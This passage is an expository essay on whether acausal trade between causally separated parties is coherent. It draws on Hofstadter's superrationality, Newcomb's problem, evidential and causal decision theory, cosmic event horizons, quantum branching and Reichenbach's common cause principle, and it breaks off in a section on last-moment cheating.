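# Whether acausal trade is coherent once causal contact with the other party is severed

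## What acausal trade is and how a choice is evaluated

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties that cannot affect each other, even by sending goods or messages. Each party does something in its own location that the other would want done there, because it expects the other to do the same. In ordinary trade, the risk of losing customers or a lawsuit helps keep traders honest. Parties to an acausal trade cannot penalize each other for cheating, so each must rely on its estimate of what the other will do. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Critics argue that acausal trade is a contradiction in terms, since trade seems to require influence.

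Suppose two colonies are so far apart that nothing either one does can reach the other. The first colony values old forest, wherever it stands, and the second values a certain body of song, wherever anyone sings it. The second colony has the forest, and the first has the singers. Each colony can give, which means using some of its own resources for what the other values, or keep those resources for itself. Giving makes the outcome 1 unit worse by the giver's values and 3 units better by the other's. Each colony chooses once, and neither will ever learn what the other did.

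People can value a forest they will never see or hear of, just as they care about the suffering of strangers in distant countries and of people who died centuries ago. The payoffs below therefore measure how well things go by each colony's values, whether or not the colony finds out. The first number in each cell is the first colony's payoff.

| | Second colony gives | Second colony keeps |
|---|---|---|
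| **First colony gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First colony keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first colony gets 1 more unit by keeping than by giving, whatever the second colony does. The second colony can reason the same way. If both act on this reasoning, each ends with 0, although each could have had 2 if both had given. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which giving is called cooperating and keeping is called defecting.

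### From the prisoner's dilemma to acausal trade

Cooperation is easy to explain when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other's defection in a later round. The one-shot game has no later round, and the standard advice is to defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter found that advice hard to accept. In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he described a test he had run by letter on twenty friends. Each friend chose a single move, which counted against all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their encounter, and two defectors earned $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated, and $19 if all had defected.

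Hofstadter hoped that all twenty of his friends would cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15. Some of the cooperators did not have the reasons he was looking for. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do, then all ideal reasoners who face the same problem must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. A player who sees this can ignore every outcome in which the players choose differently. That leaves $57 for everybody or $19 for everybody, and the first is clearly better. Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational. The definition is recursive, because superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to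 a group of superrational thinkers.

Hofstadter knew this sounds like telepathy but denied that it needs any strange sort of causation. Suppose the other players' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. A schoolgirl who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her mind about what her classmates' envelopes contain, but the figures inside stay the same. On Hofstadter's view, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating likewise changes her mind about the others' answers without altering them.

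Superrational players who share a method need not all perform the same act, either. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, twenty people are each offered a billion dollars on the condition that they are the only one to reply. If all reply, or none, nobody gets anything. The best rule for all twenty to share is to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one chosen face comes up, which produces exactly one reply a little more than a third of the time.

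Hofstadter's letters are weak evidence against any of this, since the argument concerns ideal reasoners and his friends were bright but not ideal. The letters do show how much the argument assumes, because his friends were alike in many ways and knew it, yet they still split fourteen to six.

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) placed the argument within a wider attempt to show that genuine choice is compatible with a mechanical, even deterministic, universe. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he described choosing as a computation in which the agent works out what would be the case if it performed each available act, and selects an act on that basis. He then argued that an agent sometimes has a choice about things that its act does not cause. In his example, determinism is true, and the question is whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state from which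 the laws of physics lead to his right hand being up now. If he wants the answer to be yes, he need only raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change or cause anything in the distant past, but he can rely on the past having been the way his act requires.

Drescher applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. A player who works out that cooperating is the correct solution can infer that an equally competent opponent will work out the same, so it makes sense to cooperate for the sake of the opponent's cooperation. He also thought that the person I help need not be the person who helps me, since my decision to help one person may mirror a stranger's decision to help me. He acknowledged that he had no formal theory of the relation "if I did this, that would be so", and that his argument assumed perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational. He considered it an open question whether the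 argument holds for people of limited rationality.

Acausal trade drops the requirement that the agents be alike. They may differ in their makeup and want quite different things, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. Each does need some way of estimating how the other decides. Differences can even be an advantage, as with the colonies, which have something to gain only because each can easily supply what the other values. But Hofstadter's argument relies on identical reasoning producing identical answers, so agents that differ need some other reason to think that one party's giving is correlated with the other's.

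### Newcomb's problem and the twin

That ground is firmest in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact or near copy of oneself. The players know they think alike, so one who cooperates can conclude that the other does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* nevertheless argues for defection because the player has no contact with his counterpart and is better off defecting whatever the counterpart does. It calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign but doesn't bring about anything good.

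Philosophers had met this clash before in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. People who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Yet the contents are fixed before the choice is made, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone.

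Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his $1,000 alone. The only difference in Newcomb's problem, which Lewis removes in stages, is that the chooser receives his $1 million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave the $1,000 alone.

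1. The prediction need not come before the choice. All that matters is that the chooser cannot affect it.
2. Nobody need make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could support one.
3. The best process of this kind is simulation. Put a replica of the chooser in a replica of his predicament, and see what the replica does.
4. The replica may be a bad one, and the replica nearest to hand is simply another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

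With the fourth step, the chooser gets his million if and only if the other prisoner does not take his own thousand, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

Lewis also calculated how accurate the replica must be for the puzzle to arise. The calculation averages the chooser's credence (his degree of belief) that the process predicts correctly if he takes the thousand and his credence that it predicts correctly if he declines it. Declining has the higher expected value, by the evidential method set out below, when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005. The puzzle therefore does not require perfect copies or near-infallible predictors, and can arise with a fellow prisoner whose choice matches one's own only slightly more reliably than a coin toss would.

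Lewis still thought that each prisoner should defect, however alike the two are and however sure they are of deciding alike. Defecting doesn't change what the other prisoner does, and it leaves the defector $1,000 better off than cooperating would.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, built on Lewis's point about replicas but reached the opposite conclusion. He replaces the replica with an actor who watches the player and tries to copy his move, sometimes failing. Nobody would tell this player to defect on the ground that defecting is better whatever the actor does, since what the actor does depends on the player. Leslie sees no reason to treat a replica differently if it matches the player just as reliably. His example does show that the argument for defecting assumes that the other's choice is independent of one's own. Lewis can grant this and reply that the choice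 need only be causally independent, which is true of the replica's choice but not the actor's.

A defender of taking both boxes can object that Newcomb's problem gives more money to people who choose irrationally, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher answers that Newcomb's chooser, unlike the examinee, knows how the rewards are assigned and can take that into account.

### Two ways to calculate

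Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ on how to evaluate a choice. Under EDT, one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are, while under CDT, one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) starts from the question that guides the causal approach, which is what would happen if one were to perform each act.

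Both theories have a formula. The versions here follow Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, with slight changes of notation. The evidential value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ_w C(w | a) × u(w)

Here *w* stands for a possible world, a complete way that things might be, and the sign Σ_w means that one adds up the results for all such worlds. C(w | a) is the agent's credence in *w* on the supposition that it performs *a*, and u(w) is how much the agent values *w*. The causal value of the act is

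U(a) = Σ_k C(k) × V(a & k)

where *k* stands for a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present act. C(k) is the agent's credence in that account, with no supposition about the act. V(a & k) is the evidential value of performing *a* when *k* is true.

One can also write the evidential value as a sum over dependency hypotheses, and then the two theories are easy to compare:

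V(a) = Σ_k C(k | a) × V(a & k)

The evidential calculation differs from the causal one only in replacing C(k), the reasoner's credence in a state k outside its control, with C(k | a), its credence in k given that it performs act a. A causal reasoner keeps the same credence in k whichever act it considers.

For the first colony there are just two dependency hypotheses: the second colony gives whatever the first does, or it keeps whatever the first does. Let *p* be the probability that the other gives if this colony gives, and *q* the probability that the other gives if this colony keeps. Then

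V(give) = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

V(keep) = 3q

A colony that follows EDT gives when 3p − 1 is greater than 3q, or equivalently when p − q exceeds 1/3. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the expected value is 1.7 for giving and 0.6 for keeping.

The fraction 1/3 is the loss from giving divided by the gain from receiving. Only the difference between *p* and *q* matters, so a partner's generosity alone is no reason to give. If the other colony would give with probability 0.9 in either case, an evidential reasoner keeps. But giving can be the better choice even when the partner is no more likely to give than not. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, giving scores 0.5 and keeping scores 0.3. The result agrees with Lewis's threshold. His *r* is 1/3 here, so the average reliability has to exceed 2/3. In the main example it is 0.85, the average of 0.9 and 0.8.

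For CDT the colony needs a single number, its credence *s* that the other colony gives, with no supposition about its own act. Then

U(give) = 3s − 1

U(keep) = 3s

Keeping is worth exactly 1 unit more than giving under the causal formula, whatever *s* is. If the colony is nearly certain that it will give, its value for *s* is close to 0.9, so giving is worth 1.7 and keeping 2.7. An evidential reasoner will object that no colony should expect 2.7 from keeping, because colonies that keep should expect to receive only 20 per cent of the time. The causal reasoner answers that 2.7 is what this colony, whose partner has very probably given, would get if it kept, and not a forecast of how colonies that keep will do.

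The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same disagreement as one over what may count as a state. Both camps multiply the value of each outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, but EDT requires states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires them to be causally independent. In the example, "the other colony gives" doesn't qualify as a state for EDT, because its probability is 0.9 if this colony gives and 0.2 if it keeps. An evidential reasoner can use three other states instead: the other colony gives either way (0.2), keeps either way (0.1), or does whatever this one does (0.7). These yield 1.7 and 0.6 again. A causal reasoner will reject the third state because this colony can't influence the other's act, so whether the two acts match depends causally on what this colony does.

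Not everyone accepts CDT's verdict as final, because CDT has problems of its own. Spencer discusses a case in which an agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If a reliable predictor who likes to frustrate people predicted that the agent would take one box, it put all $100 in the other. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The causal values of the two boxes must add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes a box and almost always finds it empty. This case counts against CDT but doesn't establish EDT, and some philosophers look for a third theory, such as functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

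In the colonies' case, the argument for giving rests entirely on the gap between *p* and *q*. That gap concerns what the first colony should believe, and the second colony would choose the same way if the first had never done the calculation. When two merchants trade, each hands over something to get the other to do the same. The first colony spends its unit on songs that the second will never hear, and nothing it does will save a tree. Since it cannot affect the second colony, it is unclear what it is trading with.

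## What it means for causal contact to be cut

So far we have assumed that the two colonies cannot affect each other. They could be too far apart in space or time, or one of them might not exist. What the colonies have in common depends on which of these reasons applies, and it determines whether one colony's choice can be evidence about the other's.

Two parties are in causal contact if either can physically affect the other. Because nothing travels faster than light, physicists can state exactly where this contact ends. In physics, an event is a point in space at a moment in time. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that an event's future light cone contains everything that could be reached from it at or below the speed of light, and its past light cone contains everything from which it could have been reached. A signal that a colony sends today can affect only what lies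 in the future light cone of its sending. Two colonies are therefore in causal contact if some event in the history of one lies in the future light cone of an event in the history of the other.

Discussions of acausal trade often run together four ways in which contact can be missing:

1. The parties were never in contact.
2. They were once in contact but can no longer reach each other.
3. One party can affect the other, but not the reverse.
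4. One party belongs to a course of events that never happens.

### How expansion cuts contact

In a universe that did not expand, light sent between two colonies at rest would always arrive eventually. Our universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds galaxies together within groups, but the space between groups stretches, so a signal from one group to another has to cross a gap that grows while the signal travels.

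Cosmologists keep track of this with comoving distance, which factors out the expansion, so that today's distances serve as a fixed map. Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to its size today, and c the speed of light. The distance on the map that light can still cover, starting now, is

D = c × ∫ dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future

A universe that expands forever has an event horizon if and only if this integral is finite, according to *On horizons and the cosmic landscape*. An event horizon is the distance beyond which nothing sent from here now can ever arrive.

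Suppose that space doubled in size every 12 billion years, the pace Ord expects our universe to approach. Light would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map during the first doubling, about 4.3 billion during the next, and half the previous distance in each doubling after that. The total would never pass 17.3 billion light years, however long the light travelled. *The expanding universe* (2017) contrasts exponential growth with the Einstein–de Sitter model, a universe that contains only matter and whose expansion keeps slowing down. In that model, this total grows without limit, so light eventually reaches every galaxy and there is no event horizon.

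The expansion of our universe slowed at first and later began to accelerate. Ord calculates that its event horizon is now 16.5 billion light years away. Nothing happening today in a galaxy beyond that distance will ever be visible from Earth. Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so light now arriving from galaxies at that distance has been stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. We can see many galaxies farther out, but only by light that left them long ago.

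Light sent today can still reach some galaxies that are receding from us faster than light. Galaxies recede that fast beyond about 14.4 billion light years, and contact ends farther out.

On the comoving map, the event horizon closes in by about one light year per year. Ord estimates that it encloses some 20 billion galaxies and that about three of them become unreachable each year. In roughly 150 billion years, our own group of galaxies will be unable to affect any other group.

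The expansion of the universe could cut contact between two parties with a shared history. If settlers left Earth today at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a galaxy 10 billion light years away, they would arrive but could never report back, because travellers and signals can return from at most 8.2 billion light years away. Messages that Earth sent soon after they left would keep arriving. Each side would see the other in slow motion, growing dimmer and redder, and would never see the moment contact ended. Each can therefore keep receiving news of the other's past after neither can affect the other any more.

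Two parties may never have been in contact even though light has passed between their locations. Two civilisations that both arise today, 20 billion light years apart, will never exchange a signal, although each may already be receiving ancient light from the other's galaxy. Even light that set out at the Big Bang could never reach a place more than 62.9 billion light years away, as measured today, so nothing that happens at any time in one of two places farther apart than that can affect the other.

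All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density. Davis mentions hints that it varies. In *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025), combined data from a large galaxy survey and the cosmic background radiation depart from constant dark energy by about three standard deviations, which is suggestive but short of the five physicists usually require to claim a discovery. Ord points out that dark energy could differ somewhat from the standard model and still leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach. But if the acceleration stopped for good, there would be no event horizon, and colonies that seemed lost to each other could get back in touch. The philosophical question would remain, since it asks what follows if contact is cut, but it would lose one of its most realistic examples.

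### Inflation and quantum branches

Inflation is a hypothetical period of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* describes chaotic inflationary models in which the universe consists of many domains, each with its own physical parameters, separated by highly irregular regions beyond our horizon. In versions of the theory where inflation always continues somewhere, the space between domains keeps inflating. Signals cannot cross it for the same reason they cannot cross the event horizon, but the gap grows vastly faster. *Concluding Perspective* distinguishes between galaxies that came from our own Big Bang but will never be observable and galaxies in wholly disjoint universes.

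Quantum mechanics may provide another kind of separation. On the many-worlds reading, which goes back to Hugh Everett, a measurement with two possible results produces both, each in its own branch. The two alternatives can at first affect each other through interference. But each result soon leaves different traces in the measuring device, the air and the surrounding light, and interference would then require someone to make all those traces match again. This process, called decoherence, is irreversible in practice for anything the size of a person.

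After decoherence, the linearity of quantum theory keeps the branches apart. Write |1⟩ and |2⟩ for the two branches, α and β for their weights, and U for the effect of the passage of time. Then

U(α|1⟩ + β|2⟩) = αU|1⟩ + βU|2⟩

The future of the second branch, U|2⟩, does not depend on what |1⟩ contains. If someone in the first branch writes a letter, the letter appears in U|1⟩ but does not change U|2⟩. *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) takes for granted the usual conclusion that observers in different branches cannot communicate.

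Violaris (2026), in *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, claims that standard quantum theory allows an exception. In the thought experiment, an observer called Wigner has quantum control over another observer, his friend. The friend writes a message in one branch. Wigner then reverses the process that produced the friend's state, swaps the branches and runs the process forward again, so that a different copy of the friend receives the message. Even if this works, it needs an outsider who can undo what the friend has done. Nobody could do that for a colony whose every act leaves traces in its surroundings, so decohered branches remain cut off from each other for any ordinary purpose.

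If all branches are real, two copies of a colony in different branches were once in contact, since they share a single past up to the split. (Whether anything is then left to decide is a separate worry.) If only one result ever happens, the other copy does not exist.

### Contact in one direction, and parties that are not actual

Time alone is enough to make contact one-sided. People who plant a forest affect their descendants, who cannot affect them. The descendants can find out whether their ancestors planted it, but the ancestors cannot check what their descendants do in return. Ancestors can still punish some behavior, for example by leaving a will that penalizes heirs who break its terms. Contact is also one-sided in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor can affect the chooser but not the reverse.

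Astronomers can also see galaxies that we can never affect. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light years, and Ord calculates that we could ever affect less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in it. An exchange across a one-way connection like this is only half acausal, because the earlier party's actions can still affect the later party by ordinary causation.

A signal cannot reach a party in a branch that is not actual, because that party has no location. Suppose the settlers could have turned back and founded their colony near Earth, but did not. That colony does not exist at any place or time. People still reason about what it would have done, just as they reason about options they go on to reject.

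### The next room and the next universe

Philosophers usually describe the twin prisoner's dilemma without saying what happens afterwards. Armstrong (2019), in *“Fully” acausal trade*, compares a copy of oneself in the next room, whom one will meet after both have chosen, with a copy in the next universe, whom one will never meet. Armstrong's simple way of breaking acausal trade works against the copy in the next universe but not the one in the next room, so he proposed calling a trade "fully" acausal when the agents' futures never interact.

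One commenter replied that the next-room case is mostly not acausal, because real future interaction is the main consideration. Another thought that both cases involve the same phenomenon under different circumstances, and suggested calling the next-room version "pre-causal" acausal trade.

The colonies' payoffs show what each reply gets right. A colony that gives loses 1 unit. Suppose that the colonies will meet afterwards, and that a colony found to have kept its resources will lose *k* units in later dealings. Causal decision theory then recommends giving whenever *k* is greater than 1, even if the colonies' choices are uncorrelated. With a penalty that large, cooperating with a copy in the next room is ordinary prudence. But the choices may still be correlated, and moving the copy to another universe does not weaken the correlation. A player who would cooperate in both cases is relying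 on the correlation when the copy is in another universe. When the copy is in the next room, it is hard to tell whether the player is cooperating because of the correlation or the penalty. The case with the copy in another universe is therefore the better test of whether acausal trade is coherent.

Armstrong's condition requires more than two parties being unable to affect each other. Two colonies 20 billion light years apart cannot affect each other, but ships from both could meet halfway and retaliate against each other there, even though none could return home. Ord's figures imply that the regions two present-day colonies can affect stop overlapping only when the colonies are more than 33 billion light years apart. A trade between colonies closer than that might not be "fully" acausal, even if neither can reach the other.

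### Why a correlation can outlast contact

Once two parties are fully separated, neither can make the other an offer, check whether the other has delivered, punish cheating, or build a reputation that the other could hear about. They may still share a common origin, perhaps including agreements made before they parted, and the same physical laws. The same mathematics holds for both.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle that explains how a common origin can matter after contact ends. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), suppose that events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance:

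P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

If neither A nor B causes the other, the principle states that they have an earlier common cause, C, which makes each of them more probable. It also states that A and B are independent of each other once we know whether C occurred. Reichenbach called this independence screening off.

His example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady sometimes fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. The food is tainted with probability 0.1. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not. Each is therefore ill on 17 per cent of nights, and both are ill on 7.3 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent if the illnesses were independent. So when the leading man is ill, the probability that the leading lady is also ill rises from 17 to 43 per cent. This correlation remains even if the actors leave the restaurant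 in opposite directions and never speak again.

Such a correlation can last a very long time. English words that begin with "f" often have Spanish counterparts that begin with "p", such as "father" and "padre", because both languages descend from Proto-Indo-European. The two lineages have evolved mostly independently since they split, and each has replaced some of the old words, but the correlation is still detectable. Correlated things also need not be alike. The Latin "duo" and the Armenian "erku" both mean "two", and the sounds "du" and "erk" correspond regularly although they have little in common. This is encouraging for acausal trade between unlike parties, because it would be enough for one party's giving to be correlated with the other's.

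Philosophers dispute the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* concludes that it does not appear to be universally valid. Quantum entanglement is a standard counterexample. Another is Nancy Cartwright's imaginary factory, where a process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant only when, and whenever, it makes the chemical. The process is a common cause of both, but knowing that it is running does not make them independent. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. This dispute is about whether every correlation without direct causation has a common cause that screens it off. The claim that correlation persists after contact is cut relies only on the converse, that a common cause meeting Reichenbach's conditions produces a correlation, which follows arithmetically from those conditions.

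Screening off causes more trouble for acausal trade. Suppose the founders either raised the settlers of both colonies to respect distant strangers' values or raised neither colony's settlers that way, with equal probability. A colony raised this way gives with probability 0.9, and otherwise it gives with probability 0.1. A colony that doesn't know which upbringing its settlers had will expect the other to give with probability 0.82 if it gives itself, and 0.18 if it keeps. That gap of 0.64 is well above the 1/3 that an evidential reasoner needs in order to give. But a colony that knows its founders taught this respect will expect the other to give with probability 0.9 whatever it does itself. The gap is then zero, so an evidential reasoner keeps.

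So a shared origin supports giving only to the extent that a colony doesn't already know everything about how that origin shaped it. A colony may know its upbringing well without knowing where its deliberation will lead. If the other colony inherited the same way of deliberating, that is a second common cause, and their decisions can remain correlated even after the upbringing is taken into account.

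Physical distance limits how much history two parties can share. On Ord's figures, the past light cones of two present-day colonies overlap if the colonies are less than 92.8 billion light years apart, which is twice the radius of the observable universe. On the same figures, colonies between 33 and 92.8 billion light years apart have a common past but no common future. Near the upper end of that range, however, their common past contains only hot gas shortly after the Big Bang, which is little evidence of how either colony chooses. An earlier inflationary period would extend the common past without making it better evidence.

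A mathematical fact has no date or place, so it cannot be an earlier event that causes both choices. If two colonies are certain to get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, their answers are not correlated in Reichenbach's sense, because each answer has probability 1. Yet a colony that has not done the division can expect to learn the other colony's answer from its own. Acausal trade between parties with no common past would have to rely mostly on this kind of inference, and it is contested whether the inference amounts to one choice depending on the other.

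| Case | Example | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in contact | Colonies more than 62.9 billion light years apart, or in different inflationary domains | Signals, checking, retaliation, reputation and any earlier agreement | Mathematics; usually the same physical laws; at most a common origin in the very early universe |
| Once in contact, now out of reach | Earth and settlers 10 billion light years away; decohered branches, if all are real | New signals, checks on present conduct, retaliation and reputation | A common origin, records and earlier agreements, physical laws and mathematics |
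| Contact in one direction only | Ancestors and descendants; a predictor and a chooser | The later party's power to answer or retaliate, and the earlier party's power to check | The earlier party's influence and the traces of what it did; often a common origin; physical laws and mathematics |
| One party not actual | The colony that the settlers would have founded if they had turned back | Any act or response by that party | History up to the point of divergence, and reasoning about what that party would have done |

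## The argument that acausal trade is a contradiction in terms

Two parties that can no longer reach each other may still share an origin, physical laws and mathematics. Critics can grant all of this and still deny that the parties can trade, because they think a trade needs the one thing that separation takes away. Their argument has four premises:

1. In a trade, each party performs because the other does.
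2. If one party performs because the other does, the other party influences it.
3. All influence is causal.
4. Parties to an acausal trade cannot causally affect each other.

Therefore, no acausal trade is a trade.

Performing means doing one's part, such as paying, delivering or, for the colonies, giving. The argument is valid. The first three premises imply that the parties to any trade causally influence each other, but by premise 4 the parties to an acausal trade do not. Since premise 4 follows from the definition of acausal trade, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three.

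Even in ordinary trade, a party's performance need not be caused by the other's. A customer who pays in advance does so before the goods arrive, because she expects the seller to send them if she pays and not otherwise. If two record collectors agree by phone that each will post a record to the other on Monday, neither parcel causes the other. Each collector posts hers because the other agreed to post one, and an honest collector who wasn't going to post anything would have said so. So premise 1 is plausible only if it means that each party's performance depends, by some route, on the other's doing its part, and that each performs for that reason. This report calls that requirement conditionality.

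### Three charges

People who call acausal trade a contradiction in terms may mean that the words "acausal" and "trade" contradict each other, as "married" and "bachelor" do. That is so only if premises 1 to 3 are true simply because of what "trade", "because" and "influence" mean.

They may instead be claiming that separated parties cannot do anything with the structure of a trade, whatever we call it. This claim doesn't depend on the word "trade", so it doesn't need premise 1 and can start from the idea of two parties who each do their part on condition that the other does. But it needs premises 2 and 3 to be true of the world, not only of English usage.

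Or they may mean that acausal trade is irrational, because no sensible agent would give anything up for the sake of what an unreachable party does. The four premises don't establish this. To reach that conclusion, the argument would need premise 4 and an unstated premise, that an agent has good reason to do something for the sake of a result only if doing it would help cause the result. This is roughly the view of causal decision theory (CDT).

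Each charge can fail while another succeeds. Suppose both colonies follow EDT, their choices are correlated, and both give, so each ends with 2. If CDT is correct, both acted irrationally, but that doesn't show that what they did was impossible. People make irrational trades in ordinary markets too. An evidential reasoner could also agree that trade requires causal influence and still give, because giving is evidence that the other colony gives too.

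### Why the verbal charge settles little

Some defenders say that if you insist on causality, then of course acausal trade makes no sense, since "it is in the name". They can concede that the term is contradictory with little damage to their position, because a definition can make a phrase contradictory without showing anything about the practice the phrase refers to. If a dictionary defined a letter as a message on paper, "electronic letter" would be a contradiction in terms, but people could still send email.

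One can also describe the practice without the word "trade". In a wiki entry, Pablo, MichaelA and Gertler (2020) call it a speculative form of cooperation between separated agents who can predict each other well. Nothing in this description is contradictory. Such cooperation may never happen, but definitions alone can't show that.

A similar dispute concerns "acausal communication", in which someone simulates a conversation partner from another universe and learns from what the simulated partner says. If communication requires a signal, this phrase is as contradictory as "acausal trade". Yet some people accept acausal trade and reject acausal communication, for reasons unrelated to the words. They object that the person running the simulation must decide what sort of partner to simulate, and that she will learn nothing new about such partners if she relies on what she already believes about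 them, and will be misled if she relies on anything else. Acausal trade avoids this objection because it doesn't need a message.

Defenders of acausal communication answer that people can learn things by thinking alone, such as the millionth digit of pi, and that running a simulation is a way of thinking. Even if the two sides agreed on a definition of communication, they could still disagree about whether anyone learns anything about another universe this way. Similarly, agreeing on a definition of trade would leave open what a trade needs in order to work and whether separated parties can have it.

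### What a trade requires

Mutual gain is an obvious candidate. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes trade as an exchange after which each party feels better off, and compares each possible deal with a default, the outcome if the parties did not trade. The gain need not be personal. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. An onlooker points out that one side's gain is the other's loss, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which they both support.

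Critics sometimes object that a trade has to move goods from where people make them to where people want them, which separated parties cannot do. But Rebecca and Christopher each benefit from their deal even though nothing passes between them.

A trade doesn't require an actual gain. Someone who buys a car that breaks down the next morning has still made a trade, though a bad one. The parties need only the prospect of gain, and separation doesn't remove it. However far apart the colonies are, they get 0 each by default and 2 each if both give. *Acausal Trade*, another wiki entry, gives an example with two programs. Time is the most valuable resource for one program's goal, and space for the other's. If the first runs somewhere with plenty of space and the second somewhere with plenty of time, each can do little for its own goal but a great deal for the other's. As in ordinary trade, each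 party must have something to offer that makes the trade worthwhile for the other.

Another candidate is agreement, but people sometimes trade without exchanging a word. Herodotus describes a case of silent barter in which Carthaginian merchants laid out their wares on an African beach, returned to their ships and sent up smoke. The local people then came, put down gold for the goods and withdrew. If the merchants thought the gold was enough, they took it and left. If not, they went back aboard and waited for more. Each side could still see what the other had left on the beach, so they were making offers without speaking.

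The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way of communicating. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling argued that people can also settle on terms without communicating when their interests partly conflict, which he called tacit bargaining.

Parties that were never in contact cannot have an explicit agreement, although colonies that separated could have made promises beforehand. Tacit agreement needs no signal, so it can remain possible after separation if each party can work out what the other would find obvious. That is a large assumption, because the people Schelling asked knew the same city and used the same clock, while two colonies that never met may share no such background.

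Traders usually want to verify that the other side has delivered, but some trade without verification. In another of Ord's examples, Victoria wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and her friend Paul wants to reduce global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. They could check on each other, but they trust each other enough just to ask once a year. If Victoria gave anonymously and in cash, Paul could not check, but the two would still have made a trade.

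*Counterfactual Trust* (2014) uses the term "factual trust" in discussing moral trade, where it means trust that the other party will do as agreed. Separated parties need this trust because they cannot verify anything, and they must form it without ever having dealt with each other. This makes acausal trade riskier than most trade, though all trade carries some risk.

Some ordinary exchanges also lack enforcement. Victoria or Paul may end their deal at any time, and the prospect of losing it may help keep both of them honest. A traveller who takes eggs from an unattended farm stall, leaves the money in the tin and never passes that way again has no such incentive, but she and the farmer have still traded. Without enforcement, separated parties would need some other reason to keep their side of the bargain, just as the traveller needed one.

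Now suppose that Paul had already decided to give up meat for his health, but didn't tell Victoria. They make the deal, she gives her 1 per cent, and he stops eating meat. Each can verify that the other has performed, and they could even sign a contract with penalties. But Paul would have become a vegetarian anyway. In Ord's terms, his vegetarianism is already part of the default, so the deal costs Victoria money without helping any more animals. People who make moral trades therefore need counterfactual trust as well, which is confidence that the other party would have acted differently without the deal.

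It is hard to think of an ordinary trade in which neither party's contribution is conditional on the other's. Two cousins who send each other birthday presents, and would each do so even if the other stopped, are simply giving presents. If each would stop when the other did, they are closer to trading. Many trades lack explicit agreement, verification or enforcement, but without conditionality there are only two separate acts that happen to benefit both parties.

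The central dispute is whether each party's action can still be conditional on the other's once they are separated. According to *Acausal Trade*, each party knows that if it cooperates or defects, the other will probably know this and do the same. But without contact, the other party can know this only by predicting it. A critic will say that the prediction stays the same no matter what the first party goes on to do.

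### Cheating at the last moment

If nobody can enforce the trade, a colony could plan to give, count on the other colony's commitment, and then keep its resources. *Acausal Trade* answers that a sufficiently intelligent partner could predict this change of mind too.

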